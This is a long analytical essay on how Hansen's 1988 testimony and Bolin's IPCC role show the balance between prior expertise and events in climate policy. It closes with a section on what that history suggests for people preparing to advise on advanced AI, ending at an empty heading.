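When Hansen reached the Senate, Wirth moved him to the front of the witness list so that the television crews would not miss him. Grist (2008), an environmental magazine, reported that there were 15 television cameras in the room. Senator Dale Bumpers said at the hearing that Hansen's testimony ought to make headlines in every American newspaper the next morning.

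In his spoken statement, Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, gave three conclusions:

1. The Earth was "warmer in 1988 than at any time in the history of instrumental measurements".
2. The warming was now large enough for scientists to say "with a high degree of confidence" that it had "a cause and effect relationship to the greenhouse effect".
3. In his group's computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already strong enough to start changing "the probability of extreme events such as summer heat waves".

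To explain the third conclusion, Hansen called a summer hot if it was as warm as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of a hot summer in those years was 33%. In the model, the chance in Washington was 40 to 60% in the late 1980s and 55 to 70% in the 1990s. On television that Sunday, he made the same point with two large dice. The die for the old climate had two red sides for hot summers, and the die for the end of the century had four.

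Hansen did not ask the senators to limit emissions. He ended his statement by asking for better models and more observations.

### What "99 percent" referred to

Hansen's 99% figure applied only to the claim that the planet had really warmed, rather than having a run of warm years by chance. The global temperature in 1987 was almost 0.4°C above the average for 1950 to 1980, about three times the usual year-to-year variation of about 0.13°C (one standard deviation). Hansen put the probability that this had happened by chance at about 1%, and so the probability of a real trend at about 99%.

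If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, a year three standard deviations above average should occur by chance about once in 700 years, so 1% was a cautious figure. But this calculation assumes that thirty years of data are enough to show how much the climate varies naturally. If slower natural swings were larger than those thirty years suggested, a warming of 0.4°C would be more likely to occur by chance.

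Hansen argued separately that greenhouse gases were causing the warming. The amount of warming matched his model, and the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases. He gave no percentage for his confidence in this argument, but he said that the evidence made "a very strong case" and that, in his opinion, scientists had detected the greenhouse effect.

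Philip Shabecoff combined the two claims in the next morning's New York Times, writing that Hansen was 99% certain that a buildup of carbon dioxide and other gases had caused the warming. Hansen still describes the article as an accurate account of his message, possibly because it also used a line he had prepared for the press, "it is time to stop waffling so much". He had forgotten to use it in the hearing, so he gave it to Shabecoff afterwards. A later editor's note to Revkin (2008), in *Endless Summer*, correctly applies the 99% to the rise in temperature.

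Many reporters also misreported what Hansen said about the drought. He had told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect", and the Associated Press story, republished in *The age of climate change begins* (2018), opened with this point. But Hansen says most stories had him blaming the drought on global warming. His local newspaper in New Jersey used the headline "Pollution raised risk of drought", which was fairly close to what he had said, but added underneath that a NASA expert blamed the greenhouse effect.

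Hansen was partly responsible for the confusion. In the same statement he suggested that the Atlantic was warming more slowly than the land and that this helped send hot air into the Midwest and Southeast. His model divided the world into very large blocks and did not simulate changes in ocean currents, so it was a poor tool for explaining the weather of one region. Jerome Namias, whom Hansen calls the country's most respected forecaster, was furious. Broecker phoned from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a written clarification that he could read out. Hansen refused because he feared that even a small correction would cast doubt on everything else, though he now thinks the remark about the Atlantic was a mistake.

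### The date and the open windows

Hansen had wanted a hearing in hot weather. After the rainy hearing in November, he discussed this with Pomerance and a committee staff member. David Harwood, an aide to Wirth, told Grist they had agreed to "figure out when it'd be really hot in Washington".

Some writers have gone further, claiming that Wirth picked 23 June because it was the anniversary of the hottest day ever recorded in the city. Stephen Schneider, who knew Hansen well, wrote this in a book the following year. It can't be right, because Washington's record of 106°F dates from August 1918 and July 1930. In 2015 Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post concluded that the timetable for a bill had determined the date and that the heat was a coincidence. These accounts can be reconciled, because Wirth's staff could have aimed for the summer and still had to take whatever day the Senate's schedule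 allowed. Nobody could have predicted a heat wave months ahead. A summer date did not guarantee attention either, as the June 1986 hearing had shown.

The story of the windows comes from Wirth. In 2007 he told the American broadcaster PBS that "we" had gone into the hearing room the night before and "opened all the windows", so that the air conditioning did not work during the hearing. *Newsweek* soon printed a similar account. In 2015 Wirth told Kessler that the story was untrue.

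Lipsky prefers Wirth's first version and believes that he withdrew it because opponents of climate policy were using it as evidence of manipulation. This is possible, but Wirth told the story 19 years later, and nobody seems to have produced a witness who saw the windows open. Hansen's detailed account of the day does not mention the windows. The room was hot, and people took off their jackets, but it was 98°F outside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Greenhouse Effect'* (1988), and the room was full of people and television lights. Those conditions are enough to explain why Hansen was sweating, so the story about the windows is unproven and probably false.

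### Manabe, Woodwell and Oppenheimer

Five other witnesses testified after Hansen: Syukuro Manabe, George Woodwell, Michael Oppenheimer, Daniel Dudek and William Moomaw. Manabe had been building climate models longer than Hansen and had supplied some of the main results for the Charney report. In 2021 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. At the hearing, his most visible job was to put Hansen's charts on the projector, because the microphones were fixed to the table and Hansen could not reach the projector while speaking into one.

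Manabe thought natural variation was probably the main cause of the drought. He added that warming was probably "aggravating the current dry condition", according to a copy of Shabecoff's report on the website GreenPolicy360. His view was close to Hansen's, but he put the natural cause first, which made his statement much less useful for a headline. The Associated Press called him a "soil specialist" in a report on the website of the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper.

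Woodwell, the ecologist who had opposed synthetic fuels in 1979, warned that forests might die if they could not adjust to rapid warming, and that they would then release their carbon and speed up the warming. The second part of the headline on Shabecoff's story included a call for a sharp cut in burning fossil fuels, but Hansen had not made that call in his statement.

Oppenheimer was used to making that kind of argument. He had trained as a chemical physicist at the University of Chicago and then studied atoms and molecules in space at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. In the early 1980s he left for the Environmental Defense Fund, where he first worked on acid rain. By June 1988 he had helped organise the Villach and Bellagio workshops and had testified to the Senate once, on 11 June 1986, according to the notes to *The Discovery of Climate Change* in *The Climate Book*.

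Leaving research for a campaign group gave Oppenheimer more freedom to recommend policies. It probably also made his testimony less newsworthy, since editors would have expected an environmental group to want action on pollution. Reporters still valued him as a commentator. He appeared with Hansen on the ABC programme *This Week* three days after the hearing, and in August he told the New York Times that he had "never seen an environmental issue mature so quickly".

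The immediate effect on Congress was less impressive. By Grist's count, members had introduced 32 climate-related bills by the end of 1988, and none of that year's bills became law.

### Schneider, who liked to talk

After the hearing, Hansen had about fifty telephone messages, including ten or a dozen invitations to appear on television. He disliked interviews and found it hard to speak in sensible sentences on camera, so he passed many of the requests to Oppenheimer and Schneider, who were happy to take them.

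Schneider entered the field through the same institute as Hansen. After he earned an engineering degree at Columbia University, Rasool hired him to study how particles in the air affect the climate. Hansen helped with the equations for scattered sunlight. In the resulting paper, Rasool and Schneider suggested that pollution might cool the planet towards an ice age. According to Hansen, the paper also underestimated the greenhouse effect by about half because of an error in Schneider's program.

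Hansen and Schneider went hiking together, but they had different habits. Schneider would stand in Hansen's doorway and talk while Hansen tried to keep working. After Schneider moved to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, he edited *Climatic Change*, gave interviews and wrote popular books, including one in 1989 with a chapter on dealing with the media. A 1990 article in *Science* described Hansen as a witness and Schneider as a preacher.

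Schneider had long experience with journalists, but he did not always support Hansen. He criticised Hansen's paper when Sullivan rang him for comment in 1981, and he published Rasool's attack in his journal. In 1988 he was hesitant about Hansen's claim that people were already changing the climate, but he saw how useful the summer had been. In *Global Warming*, a paper for the National Academies, Schneider writes that drought, heat, fires, a hurricane and floods in Bangladesh "catapulted" the greenhouse effect into public awareness. His list does not include a Senate hearing.

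Schneider was ready to speak whenever a journalist called, while Hansen mostly testified when invited and then tried to get back to work. In June 1988, Hansen's testimony attracted more attention than anything Schneider said, perhaps partly because Hansen had something new to announce and worked for the government.

### Besel on how Hansen changed his testimony

Besel, a scholar of rhetoric, argues that Hansen succeeded in 1988 partly because he had learned how to talk to non-scientists, and not only because he was lucky. In his 1986 and 1987 testimony, Hansen began with his methods and attached so many qualifications to his findings that senators could not tell how sure he was. In 1988 he began with his conclusions, left out most of the method and connected his graphs to the current weather.

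Besel uses a scale that the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar devised for scientific statements. It runs from type 1, open speculation, to type 5, facts that everyone takes for granted. Scientific papers contain many statements of types 2 and 3, which include words such as "may" or references to evidence. Journalists tend to remove these qualifiers, which makes a finding seem more certain. Besel thinks that Hansen removed some of them himself, so the senators and reporters had less to misunderstand.

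The press coverage partly supports Besel. The Washington Post printed one article about the 1986 testimony, neither the Post nor the New York Times covered the 1987 testimony, and both reported the 1988 hearing. But the speech was only one of the things that had changed. The drought alone would have brought more reporters to almost any climate hearing that week, and television producers had pictures of dying crops to show with Hansen's words.

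Besel also makes the 1988 speech sound more certain than it was. He says that Hansen spent only one sentence, near the end, on what he did not yet understand, but the transcript contains several others. Hansen said that some of the signs of greenhouse warming were "at best just beginning to emerge" and that scientists needed more data. He admitted that temperatures in the far north did not look exactly as they should, and called his model "an imperfect tool".

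Still, Besel is right that Hansen had become a better witness. Hansen says he wanted his three conclusions to be unambiguous, and he wrote the "waffling" line specifically for the media. He was much clearer than he had been with Chafee, mainly because he put the qualifications after the conclusions.

### The budget office's changes in 1989

Hansen prepared more thoroughly for his next major hearing, but it went worse. Senator Albert Gore had asked him to testify on 8 May 1989 about climate models. Hansen wanted to correct the impression that global warming meant only drought. His group had found that warming should make both dry and wet extremes more common, with worse droughts in some places and heavier rain in others.

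As a federal employee, Hansen had to submit his written testimony for review. On Friday 5 May, NASA told him that the White House's Office of Management and Budget wanted changes. *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen, 2024) reproduces them. The office wanted him to describe his findings on drought, storms and temperature as "estimates from evolving computer models and not as reliable predictions". It also wanted him to say that scientists did not know how much human activities and natural processes each contributed to the forces changing the climate.

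The third change was only a few words long. Hansen had written that "many policy options" would slow the growth of carbon dioxide and also make economic and environmental sense for other reasons. The office changed this to say that "any policy options" to slow it should make sense for other reasons, which turned his encouraging observation into a condition that every climate policy would have to meet.

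Hansen objected, and the budget office made one concession. It let him exclude chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, from the sentence about natural causes, because they were undeniably man-made. He left the office's changes in the official text but faxed Gore to suggest asking about the first change during the hearing, so that he could say the opinion was the budget office's and not his own.

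Gore saw a chance to put pressure on the Bush administration, which was divided over an international climate convention. John Sununu, the chief of staff, opposed one, while the head of the Environmental Protection Agency supported it. Gore asked Hansen to speak to the New York Times over the weekend. On Monday morning, before Hansen testified, the paper ran the story on its front page under the headline "Scientist Says Budget Office Altered His Testimony".

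Television crews filled the hearing room, and the evening news led with the censorship. Hardly anyone reported the new findings on drought and rain. Hansen held up a tiny Christmas-tree bulb to show that greenhouse gases were adding about one watt of extra heat to every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is an enormous amount of energy over the whole planet, but he later learned that viewers had probably wondered why anyone would worry about such a small light.

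The White House said there would be no retaliation. Hansen told Weart that Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, had defended him to Sununu. Hansen could testify as he did partly because he had protectors in both parties, although he complained that neither was ever quite happy with a government scientist who did not take its side.

### Hansen's distance from the IPCC

Hansen contributed to the IPCC mostly by sending its authors what they asked for, such as his temperature record and model results. He was sometimes a contributing author but never took a large part in the work.

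Hansen had distrusted big assessments since 1983, when the academy's report *Changing Climate* put the likely warming at the lower end of the range. He traced the low estimate to MacCracken's assumption that the climate takes 15 years to respond to extra carbon dioxide, whatever its sensitivity. In a 1985 paper, Hansen's group calculated that the response time grows roughly with the square of the sensitivity, so a planet twice as sensitive takes about four times as long to respond. For a sensitivity of 3 or 4°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, Hansen estimated a delay of about 100 years. Much of the warming from past emissions would then be still to come, so a small rise in temperature so far would not show that the sensitivity was low.

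Hansen concluded that a large report can depend on a few pages that one or two people write and almost nobody else checks. In 2000 he thought the IPCC had the same problem, although this time he believed its authors were too pessimistic. Carbon dioxide was growing at close to the rate in their lowest scenario, and he said some of their methane figures were too high by a factor of three. He could have argued this at the meetings, but thousands of people were involved by then, and he did not expect to change anything.

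## How much was prior expertise and how much was later events

Bolin and Hansen had studied the climate for years before most politicians took an interest in it. Both became far more important in 1988, a year of severe drought that came soon after the ozone treaty. Their careers alone could be explained by either knowledge or luck. A few cases help separate the two because either events or expertise changed while the other stayed much the same.

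### What the events supplied

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, which no model had predicted. The ozone hole helps explain the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but not the Vienna Convention, which governments had adopted two months before the report.

The ozone hole also made an impression on the public. According to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), another of Weart's essays in AIP's online history, television showed coloured maps of the missing ozone, and many people came to think that ozone loss and global warming were the same problem. It is hard to say how much this helped climate scientists. Even at the height of interest in ozone, newspapers and television ran many more stories about climate change. The effect on diplomats is easier to trace, since Tolba wanted to do for the climate what he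 had done for ozone.

The drought of 1988 had a much faster effect, and every available measure of attention went up. Towns rationed water, shops ran out of air conditioners, and the Mississippi fell so low that barges could not move. Reporters kept asking whether the greenhouse effect was to blame, and AIP suggests that the repeated question half convinced many people that it was.

| Measure | Before the summer of 1988 | Afterwards |
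|---|---|---|
| Americans who had heard or read about the greenhouse effect | 38% in 1981 | 58% in September 1988, 79% in 1989 |
| American newspaper articles on global warming | The 1987 total | Ten times as many in 1988 |
| Climate articles in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazines | Steady since the mid-1970s | Three times as many by the autumn of 1988 |
| Significant climate articles in journals such as *Nature* and *Science* | One or two a year | Almost one a week |

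Besel, following Weart, cites the rise in public awareness from 38% to 79% as a sign of Hansen's influence. But AIP estimates that about half of Americans already knew of the problem when the summer began. If that is right, about 12 points of the 41-point rise came before the drought, 8 during the summer and 21 in the following year, when the dispute over the White House's changes to Hansen's testimony was also in the news. These figures are rough because each poll has an error of a few points and the early-summer estimate is approximate.

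The polls also measure awareness better than worry. In 1981, nearly two thirds of respondents called the problem somewhat or very serious after pollsters described it, though most of them would not have brought it up themselves.

On 27 September 1988, Margaret Thatcher called global warming a key issue in a speech to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science. She then gave climate research more money, although the American Institute of Physics notes that most of the money was relabelled or came from other programmes. Her speech came too late to explain anything that happened that summer, but it probably made the subject more respectable among conservatives.

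Scientists contributed to all of these events except the drought. Researchers discovered the ozone hole, and their evidence made the Montreal Protocol possible. Thatcher had trained as a chemist and could follow what scientists told her. Crispin Tickell, a diplomat who had published a book on climate in 1977, is usually credited with suggesting the topic to her. So some of the apparent luck in Bolin's or Hansen's career came from other people's expertise.

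Even the effect of the 1988 drought depended on prior expertise. The droughts of the 1930s badly damaged American farms, but hardly anyone connected dry weather with carbon dioxide, so the government responded by protecting soil and planting trees. By 1988 the theory linking the two was well developed, and reporters could easily find scientists to explain it.

### Kingdon, Downs and Haas

Three well-known theories make different predictions about when governments and the public listen to experts.

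Kingdon, who came up with the idea of the policy window, thought that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. A window opens when they come together, and someone has to attach a proposal to the problem before it closes. If he is right, events mostly determine when governments act, and earlier expert work determines which proposals are ready. An expert who brings a problem but no proposal would get attention but little else. Hansen's testimony fits this quite well, because he proposed no policy and none of that year's climate bills became law.

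The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. Experts know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms people and makes them confident that someone can fix it. They gradually learn what fixing it would cost and lose interest, and another problem takes its place. Downs expected some effects to last, such as new agencies and a higher average level of attention. In his theory, a scientist's influence on the public depends mostly on being available at the right moment, and it should weaken within a few years however good the science is.

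The political scientist Peter Haas was more interested in officials than in the public. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. Governments turn to these experts when they face a technical problem they don't understand, and the experts gain influence as they move into ministries and international bodies. Franz cites Haas's study of the plan to clean up the Mediterranean. The plan depended on scientists who agreed with one another and had access to senior officials. Haas's theory predicts that experts can also have influence in quiet years, provided they hold the right posts.

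The sociologist Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, makes the argument closest to Downs's. He argues that scientists' claims about warming attracted little public attention until the drought created a "social scare", and that people became less receptive as the scare wore off.

The press figures only partly support this. AIP reports that coverage sank after the summer of 1988, and that the winter of 1989 was particularly cold. But the number of newspaper articles kept rising in the following years, and according to Franz, international media attention did not peak until 1990. Both can be true if the summer was the busiest season and the yearly totals kept growing. A weather scare alone would probably have faded sooner. By 1990 the IPCC was publishing its first report and governments were preparing to negotiate a treaty, so reporters had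 other reasons to write about the climate. After the peak, coverage fluctuated around a much higher level than in the early 1980s, as Downs would have expected.

### Witnesses with and without a drought

Hansen's testimony in November 1987 and June 1988 is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. He described results from the same model to the same Senate committee both times, but only the second hearing made the news. His expertise hardly changed in those seven months, so it cannot explain the difference.

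The weather's effect is hard to isolate because other things changed too. In 1988 Hansen spoke more plainly, claimed that the warming had already begun, testified first, and made sure in advance that reporters would come. Besel puts most weight on the plainer speech. Other witnesses provide a partial check on this. Wallace Broecker warned senators bluntly in January 1987, but the newspapers were covering a severe winter storm and did not quote him. Syukuro Manabe testified during the drought, immediately after Hansen, but was more cautious about what had caused it.

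| | No drought in the news | Drought in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious or technical | Hansen, November 1987: nothing in the two leading newspapers | Manabe, June 1988: brief mentions |
| Blunt | Broecker, January 1987: no newspaper quoted him | Hansen, June 1988: front pages and national television |

A witness seems to have needed both a drought and a blunt message to get press coverage. But the table has only one person on one day in each cell, and the messages were not equally newsworthy. Broecker predicted harsh changes, whereas Hansen said they had already started. Manabe also had the disadvantage of speaking after Hansen, when reporters already had their story.

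All six witnesses at the June 1988 hearing spoke in the same heat to the same senators and reporters. Hansen received more attention than Manabe, whose reputation among scientists was at least as high. Among people who were already experts, then, more expertise did not bring more attention.

This comparison can't show how much expertise mattered, because it includes no witnesses without expertise. It also can't separate the effect of Hansen's message from the effects of his job at NASA, his place at the top of the witness list and his existing contacts. The contacts may have mattered a good deal. According to AIP, American journalists tended to follow the New York Times in deciding what counted as science news, and the Times relied on Walter Sullivan, who had been listening to Hansen since around the beginning of the decade. Hansen therefore came to the hearing with a standing among journalists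 that he had built over years, and some of his advantage over the other witnesses came from that standing rather than from luck or a better speech.

### Expert reports without an event

The presidential advisers' report of 1965, the Charney report of 1979 and the academy's report of 1983 were published when no drought or ozone hole was drawing attention to the issue. They informed officials about the problem and helped secure some research money, but energy policy did not change. This suggests that expertise alone could make carbon dioxide a government concern, though a fairly low priority.

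Those reports had weaker evidence behind them than scientists had by 1988, and they rarely recommended a new energy policy. Franz found that scientists at the 1985 Villach meeting gave bolder advice on much the same evidence. The press still ignored the meeting, so scientists' timidity doesn't explain the lack of headlines. Villach did influence people who already worked on the subject, including Tolba and the Washington officials who argued about his letter. Haas's theory explains this better than Downs's, because the scientists and UN officials had influence through their posts while most of the public had never heard of Villach.

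The two reports of 1983 got more attention than dry technical documents usually do, mainly because they disagreed, and the dispute reached national television. According to AIP, one historian thinks this was when climate change first came fully into public view. By 1984, however, the number of books and articles on the subject was falling again. A quarrel between experts could therefore draw some of the attention that a dramatic event would, but only briefly.

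The case of ozone shows that experts can influence policy without a disaster. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans, could destroy ozone. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The warning had set off a lively public controversy, but nobody had yet seen the damage. Companies could switch to other propellants fairly cheaply, whereas coal and oil had no cheap substitute. The climate reports may have failed to change policy more because of the cost of change than because their authors lacked influence.

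### Decisions that came before the heat

By Agrawala's dates, the WMO decided in 1987 to ask for an intergovernmental assessment, so the hot summer of 1988 could not have caused that decision. The ozone talks did influence it, because they had made some of the officials wary of Tolba.

It is also an awkward case for Haas, who would expect governments to turn to the experts for advice. Some American officials supported a new panel because they distrusted the experts who were already giving advice. The governments wanted more control over these scientists but still needed them, and they elected Bolin, a member of the old advisory group, to chair the panel.

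Planning for the Toronto conference also began before the heat. In May 1986, Canada's environment minister offered to host it, and Franz points out that nobody planning it in early 1987 could have foreseen how prominent it would be.

In West Germany, climate change became a public issue before the American drought. A group within the German Physical Society wrote a report warning of a "climate catastrophe" and presented it at a press conference in January 1986. Newspapers and magazines illustrated the story with pictures of cracked earth and Cologne Cathedral standing in the North Sea. Franz says the report drove the agenda for climate policy in Germany, where a parliamentary commission published its first findings in 1988.

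So scientists could reach the public without a drought, at least in a country with an established Green party. German scientists had some luck too, because the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 set off a national argument about energy. The method also had a drawback. According to AIP, most scientists quickly backed away from the report's apocalyptic tone, but the phrase stayed in use.

### Counting two expert panels

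Histories of climate policy concentrate on people who became important. A fairer method is to follow every member of groups chosen before 1988 for other reasons. Two convenient groups are the nine-member Charney panel of 1979 and the six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) of 1986.

The number of Charney panel members who moved into policy posts depends on how such a post is defined. Two members took up leading positions in government or intergovernmental bodies concerned with weather or climate after joining the panel. Bolin became chairman of the IPCC in 1988, and James Baker, an oceanographer, ran the US agency NOAA from 1993 to 2001. Charney died in 1981. The other six (Akio Arakawa, Robert Dickinson, Richard Goody, Cecil Leith, Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch) spent their later careers mainly in research.

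Bolin was the only member of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases who moved from research into a policy role after joining it. Manabe continued to build models, and Georgy Golitsyn ran a research institute in Moscow. Mohamed Kassas had been president of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, but before he joined the group.

| Group | Members | Later policy posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
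| Charney panel, 1979 | 9 | Bolin, Baker | 22% |
| AGGG, 1986 | 6 | Bolin | 17% |
| Both groups, counting Bolin once | 14 | Bolin, Baker | 14% |

The AGGG's share would rise from one in six to three in six under a looser definition of a policy role that included Kenneth Hare and Gordon Goodman. Hare led a review of nuclear safety for the government of Ontario in the late 1980s, and Goodman ran the Stockholm Environment Institute, which does research for policymakers.

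These shares are very weak evidence of an ordinary climate scientist's chances of a policy appointment. The Charney panel had only nine members, so one more appointment would raise its share from 22% to 33%. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 60%.

Charney and the AGGG's sponsors picked people who were already eminent, so the members of the two groups were not a random sample. Bolin had already led GARP by 1979, so his place on Charney's panel was more a result of his standing than a cause of it. The AGGG is an even weaker test of how much early expertise mattered, because by 1986 its sponsors already wanted advice on climate policy.

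A better denominator would be everyone who worked seriously on climate change in the mid-1970s, which Weart estimates was roughly a hundred people at most. Bolin, Baker and Houghton would be about 3% of a hundred, if all three belong in that group. Even if a careful search found three times as many people in comparable posts, the rate would be below 10%. The number who could succeed was also limited, because the IPCC has one chairman at a time and NOAA has one head. If twice as many eminent scientists had studied the climate in 1975, the share who later held these posts would probably have been about half as large.

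Baker's career also shows how much could depend on an election. He had spent ten years running a consortium of American oceanographic institutions in Washington, so he was an obvious candidate to lead NOAA. But he was appointed by Bill Clinton, whose vice-president was Albert Gore, and if George H. W. Bush had won a second term, his administration might well have preferred someone else.

### Who could have replaced Bolin?

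By 1988 several people could have chaired the IPCC competently. John Houghton had run a national weather service and an international research committee, but making him chair would have upset the agreement that Britain would lead the working group on science. James Bruce of Canada had chaired the Villach meeting and later co-chaired the IPCC's working group on economics. Robert White had more experience than either, but many governments would have objected to an American. If Bolin had been unavailable, the delegates would probably have found someone else quickly.

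He was harder to replace in 1967, when GARP needed its first chairman. The field was much smaller, and few other senior meteorologists could have worked so easily with both Americans and Russians.

The IPCC would have existed without Bolin, but it might have worked differently. Agrawala says that the WMO and UNEP had steadily less influence on the panel after 1988, and that Bolin led the group that took over. By the second assessment, the working group on impacts sent its draft chapters through two full rounds of review, the first involving 700 experts from 58 countries. Bolin did not design this system alone, since critics and treaty negotiators were also demanding more openness. A less patient chairman might have conceded less to them, or lost control of the process.

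Prior expertise mattered a great deal for reaching a position, but mostly as an entry requirement. Nobody seriously considered a chairman who did not know the science. Among those who did, a record of running international committees and the trust of several governments counted for more than further scientific distinction. Events created the posts and sometimes determined when they became vacant. They had much less to do with Bolin's qualifications, which he had built up over twenty years without knowing he was preparing for this kind of job.

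### Who could have replaced Hansen?

Global warming would very probably have been a big story by the end of 1988 even without Hansen. The Senate committee would still have heard five other expert witnesses during a drought, and Michael Oppenheimer and Stephen Schneider also explained the greenhouse effect on television. The Toronto conference opened four days after the hearing, and the Yellowstone fires and Hurricane Gilbert followed.

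Other experts could easily have commented on a hot summer in Hansen's place, but another government scientist would probably not have said so firmly in June 1988 that the warming had begun and that greenhouse gases were the cause. AIP reports that many climate experts thought Hansen had gone beyond the evidence, and some respected scientists rebuked him in public. The IPCC did not adopt even the cautious word "discernible" to describe human influence on climate until 1995.

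Hansen's 1981 paper reached the front page of the New York Times without a drought, but interest faded within a few years. His 1988 testimony was stronger. In a cool, wet summer it might still have drawn somewhat more attention than the paper did, but it would hardly have led newspapers to print ten times as many articles about global warming as they had the year before.

Later events mattered more than any scientist's expertise for the timing and size of public attention in the United States. Prior expertise supplied the explanation that led people to connect a drought with carbon dioxide. Without it, they might have worried only about water and crops. Expertise mattered more inside governments and UN agencies, where experts had influence before the public was paying attention. Events still had an effect there, since the success of the ozone talks made the experts more ambitious.

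### What neither could change

By 1989 scientists who wanted action had nearly everything they had previously lacked: stronger evidence, public attention, a new intergovernmental panel and the Montreal Protocol as a model. That year representatives of 66 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands to discuss limits on greenhouse gases. Early drafts called for countries to freeze emissions by 2000 and then reduce them.

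The United States refused to accept a deadline. According to the American Institute of Physics, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union followed its lead, although Thatcher had made her speech to the Royal Society only the year before. The final declaration said that industrialised countries should stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible".

Britain was willing to pay for research but would not accept a deadline. Research was cheap, while a limit on coal and oil would have affected the whole economy. Climate science was less settled than ozone science by then, but doubt about the size of the warming does not explain Britain's position. The cost of acting and the interests of the largest emitters seem to have affected outcomes more than either the scientists' expertise or the hot summer. Bolin and Hansen may have made some later policies possible or brought them forward, but there is no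 good way to measure this from the record of these years.

The Montreal Protocol was probably the most effective early limit on greenhouse gases. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons, which warm the planet as well as destroying ozone, and scientists realised decades later that this had prevented a great deal of warming. The negotiators had been thinking mainly about skin cancer and damage to crops and wildlife.

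## What the climate precedent says to people preparing for advanced AI

In 2026 governments and the UN want advice on artificial intelligence, much as they wanted advice on the climate in 1988. Someone who hopes to give such advice one day might look at Bolin and Hansen and decide to start studying now. The argument has four steps:

1. When climate became a political issue, people who had studied it for years had influence.
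2. They had influence because they had prepared.
3. Advanced AI will create a similar demand for experts.
4. So people who become experts on advanced AI now will probably have influence later.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Several writers each make part of it, mostly with examples from outside climate policy, and this section combines those parts.

### Who comes close to making it

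MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a careful case for preparing early. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, which they call an intelligence explosion. But they accept that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster.

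Training people takes years. If humans stay in control, they will still make the most important decisions, and they may not be able to learn the background once events speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want at least a few people to gain deep knowledge of each problem the two foresee, such as who may claim resources in space and what rights conscious AI systems should have.

This supports the fourth step, but it is based on how fast AI might advance, not on the careers of earlier experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't promise that officials will listen to the people who prepare. They point out that the standing officials look for in advisers is largely a matter of "personal acquaintance, loyalty, and ideological conformity".

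Other writers recommend preparing proposals before a crisis. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI policy, gives three examples. The US Treasury had a three-page plan ready months before the 2008 financial crisis. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress, published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and the government carried out roughly 80% of them over the next five years. Surveillance proposals that predated the attacks of 11 September 2001 became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks.

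Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* similarly suggests drafting rules that have no chance of passing today, so that they are ready after an AI accident. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* gives readers similar advice about their own plans.

Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts that this should work, and Hansen, who had no proposal in 1988, is a good example of what happens otherwise. But a proposal can be useful after a few months, so these cases give little evidence about whether to spend ten years becoming an expert. The Treasury and the commission also had the government's attention already. An outsider with an equally good three-page plan might have had no one to send it to.

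The closest argument about expert communities concerns nuclear weapons. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, recommends Adler's study of how a group of scientists and strategists produced the ideas behind arms control agreements.

### How writers on AI use climate

Most writers on AI who look to climate history are interested in the IPCC itself rather than in how its chairs came to the role. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modeled partly on the IPCC, that would assess the evidence for governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, should learn from the IPCC's methods, including how it involves governments while protecting its scientists' independence. The paper also says the IPCC has materially improved climate outcomes,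 which is hard to show from the IPCC's early years.

Other work compares policies. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, draw lessons from climate change policy. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* also draws on the experience of the American energy industry.

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate specialist warns AI safety campaigners not to expect too much from facts or crises. Climate campaigners spent years improving their graphs in the hope that people who understood the science would demand action. They also waited for a disaster big enough to force a response, but neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the floods in Pakistan in 2022 led to a response in proportion to the problem. The specialist agrees with the writer Roman Krznaric that rapid change needs a crisis,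 a disruptive movement and ready-to-use ideas at the same time. On this view, AI policy already has plenty of ideas but lacks a movement, so another expert would not add much.

The essay also lists ways the comparison fails. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. It is harder to argue for restraint with AI because people claim it will cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels. Climate scientists also had many years to build a consensus.

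Schwab, who works on climate governance, thinks people working on AI policy ignore the lessons of climate policy. When a reader of *What AI governance can learn from climate* asked her for practical advice, she suggested binding limits on what companies may deploy, treaties with serious consequences for leaving, and campaigns that work through existing political networks. She recommended using existing networks because trust and access to parliaments are scarce and take time to build. That is a reason to start a policy career early, but Schwab thinks AI campaigners would do better to work with people who already have that trust than to build their own.

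### Did the early experts have influence because they had prepared?

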